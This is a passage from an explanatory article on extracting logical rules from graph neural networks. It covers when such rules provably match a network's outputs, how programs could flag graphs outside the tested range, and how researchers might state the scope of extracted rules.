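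Rules that fail on some graphs can still be provably correct on others. The network with a weight of −0.2 gives the same outputs as the original small network on graphs where no node has a C-neighbour. The two original rules are therefore equivalent to it on all such graphs, including ones much larger than the training graphs.

If nodes can have up to one C-neighbour, three rules are equivalent to the network. It predicts H for a node that meets at least one of these conditions:

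- The node has A, at least two B-neighbours and no C-neighbour.
- It has A and at least three B-neighbours.
- It has at least four B-neighbours.

The last rule fails when a node has two C-neighbours, because a node that lacks A and has four B-neighbours then scores only 0.8. Raising the limit on C-neighbours requires more rules, and without a limit, no finite set of rules is equivalent to this network.

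It would be harder to find a useful condition of this kind for networks with several layers, and to prove that the rules hold under it, because a negative weight can act through intermediate nodes.

Even without a proof, a program can flag graphs outside the range on which researchers tested the rules. It could record the predicates, the neighbourhood shapes and the largest number of neighbours of each kind in the tested graphs. LogicXGNN already stores a code for every neighbourhood shape in its training graphs, so it could give no answer for a graph containing a shape with no stored code, instead of treating that shape as absent.

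Such checks can miss failures. In the example where A and B-neighbours never occurred together in training, a new node with A and two B-neighbours is within the tested range for each property, but the rule is wrong about it. A program could also check for new combinations of properties, but 20 yes-or-no properties have over a million combinations, most of which will be missing from any training set. The same difficulty arises with shapes. *GnnXemplar* found that shapes rarely repeat exactly in large real-world graphs, so a strict check would flag most nodes and leave few for the rules to explain.

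*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state which questions an explanation is supposed to answer, what form it may take and how they measure its errors. For extracted rules, the questions should specify the range of graphs they cover. Others can check a claim such as "These rules agreed with the network on 3,000 molecules of up to 40 atoms", and a chemist with a 90-atom molecule would know from it not to rely on the rules.
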